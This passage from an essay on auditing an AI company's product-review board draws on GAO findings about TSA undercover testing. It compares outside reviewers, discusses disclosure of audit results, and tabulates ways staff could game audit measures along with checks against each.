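The company's internal auditors are the cheapest choice and already have access to the files. But they work for the same executives as the reviewers, and experience at American airports suggests that insiders get flattering results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through security with fake bombs and other threats. Some testers come from headquarters, and others work for the TSA at the airport they are testing.

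GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two groups' results on the same kinds of test, using about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught more of the threats when local staff ran the test, in all three six-month periods. The differences exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the differences were within the limit.

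Screeners passed every local test that GAO's staff watched, but failed many of the tests run by headquarters. The staff found two likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, where the screeners could see him. At another, a screener said that they often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. The roughly 80 local teams also assembled their own fake threats, some of which may have been easier to spot.

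A separate TSA office, Inspection, ran its tests more carefully. It chose airports at random and told the local director only moments before it began. It tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads quickly after the first test. It also decided in advance which results to exclude, and required a confidence interval with every detection rate.

In a company, word would spread even faster. The auditors could avoid this by keeping the results to themselves until they had finished all 24 cases. But that might leave a serious weakness in place for months, so they need to agree beforehand on what kind of miss would end the test early.

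Outside reviewers depend less on the executives. In Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, the authors compare several candidates:

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firm | Long experience of compliance reviews | Little knowledge of advanced AI |
| AI evaluation firm, such as METR or Apollo Research | Knows the models and their risks | No experience of compliance reviews |
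| Security audit firm | Used to handling sensitive information | Little knowledge of advanced AI |
| Law firm | Skilled at interviewing staff | Little technical knowledge |

They suggest combining an accounting firm with AI specialists, which seems sensible for a deployment board. The accountants could reconstruct the 400 cases while the specialists wrote the planted flaws.

Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the company pays them. Homewood and colleagues warn that an outside firm may be lenient with a large client it wants to keep, especially if it also sells the client other services. The company's board of directors could address this by hiring the firm for a fixed number of years, so that the firm could not lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

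Staff may also withhold information from outsiders because they fear retaliation or own shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed. The company's lawyers may worry that a written record of a known danger would help someone sue. Private, anonymous interviews would reduce the fear of retaliation but not the financial interest in the launch.

A compliance review checks only whether a company follows its own rules. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, have committed to commissioning such reviews of their safety frameworks. A company could pass even if its framework permits dangerous products, just as a board can apply a poor standard consistently. If the framework is vague enough, almost any conduct will pass.

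The company also controls what voluntary reviewers see. In 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the published assessment, and a plan to verify how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through. They want outside experts, government assessors or both to examine what companies report. Apollo does such testing itself, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but the redactions are a fair argument for it.

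A regulator could insist on access and give every company the same test. American clinical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose contents only the testers know, and they face sanctions if they refuse. But few regulators could write convincing flaws for an AI product without help, and a fixed national set of test cases would soon leak. The regulator might do better to approve the testers, check their methods and let them write new cases each year.

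Someone has to act on the audit's findings, whoever runs it. Starting in 2015, the TSA's Inspection office referred nine weaknesses found in its tests to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. By September 2018, the process had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. An audit of a deployment board should assign an owner and a deadline to every flaw the board missed.

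### What to publish

The options Homewood and colleagues suggest for publishing results range from an acknowledgement that a review took place to a public summary, plus detailed results for key stakeholders. Customers would learn almost nothing from the acknowledgement alone, and it could reassure them when the results were bad.

A useful summary for the hypothetical company would fit on one page. It would report what happened to the 400 submissions, how many times executives overruled the reviewers, and the four counts from the planted proposals with their confidence intervals. It would also state who chose the cases, what counted as a detection, which results the auditors excluded, and when they set those rules.

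The planted flaws should stay secret for as long as the testers want to reuse them. Some details of real products will also be too sensitive to publish, particularly those that would show an attacker how to misuse a model. Stix and colleagues recommend sharing such information about internal AI systems with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. The same people could receive the full audit, so that someone outside the product teams could check the summary against the evidence.

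### How people could game the measures

If executives think six refusals are too few, they might tell the board to refuse 5% of products, or 20 a year. Product teams could easily supply the other 14 by submitting projects they had already decided to abandon. The refusal rate would more than triple without making any customer safer. Auditors can look for this by checking whether refused projects still had staff and money when the board turned them down.

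Conditions are even easier to inflate. A reviewer can require a warning label that the team had designed months earlier, so the reviewer looks strict and the team loses no time. The dated copy of the first plan would show that the label was already in it. Checking the product six months later would show any conditions that the team accepted but never carried out.

| Measure | How to game it | How to check |
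|---|---|---|
| Review time | Leave the file open during lunch | Ask the reviewer to name the product's main risk |
| Agreement between panels | Let the second panel see the first one's notes | Compare the wording of their reasons |
| Detection of planted flaws | Tip off the reviewers or plant obvious flaws | Have outsiders write the cases, and ask reviewers which ones they suspected |
| Overrulings by executives | Persuade reviewers to drop objections before writing them down | Interview reviewers in private and compare drafts |
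| Compliance with the company's framework | Keep the commitments vague | Rewrite them to state what will trigger which action |

Some of these tricks don't require dishonesty. A reviewer who knows that executives will overrule her may drop an objection to save everyone a meeting. The company's records would then show that executives overruled no one that year, which could look like respect for the reviewers' judgement.

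Homewood and colleagues suggest paying staff bonuses for compliance and penalising them for breaches. That may encourage people to follow clear rules, such as keeping a dated copy of every plan. Tying bonuses to the detection rate would be risky, because reviewers would gain from learning which proposals were fake, and the people who knew would often be their colleagues.
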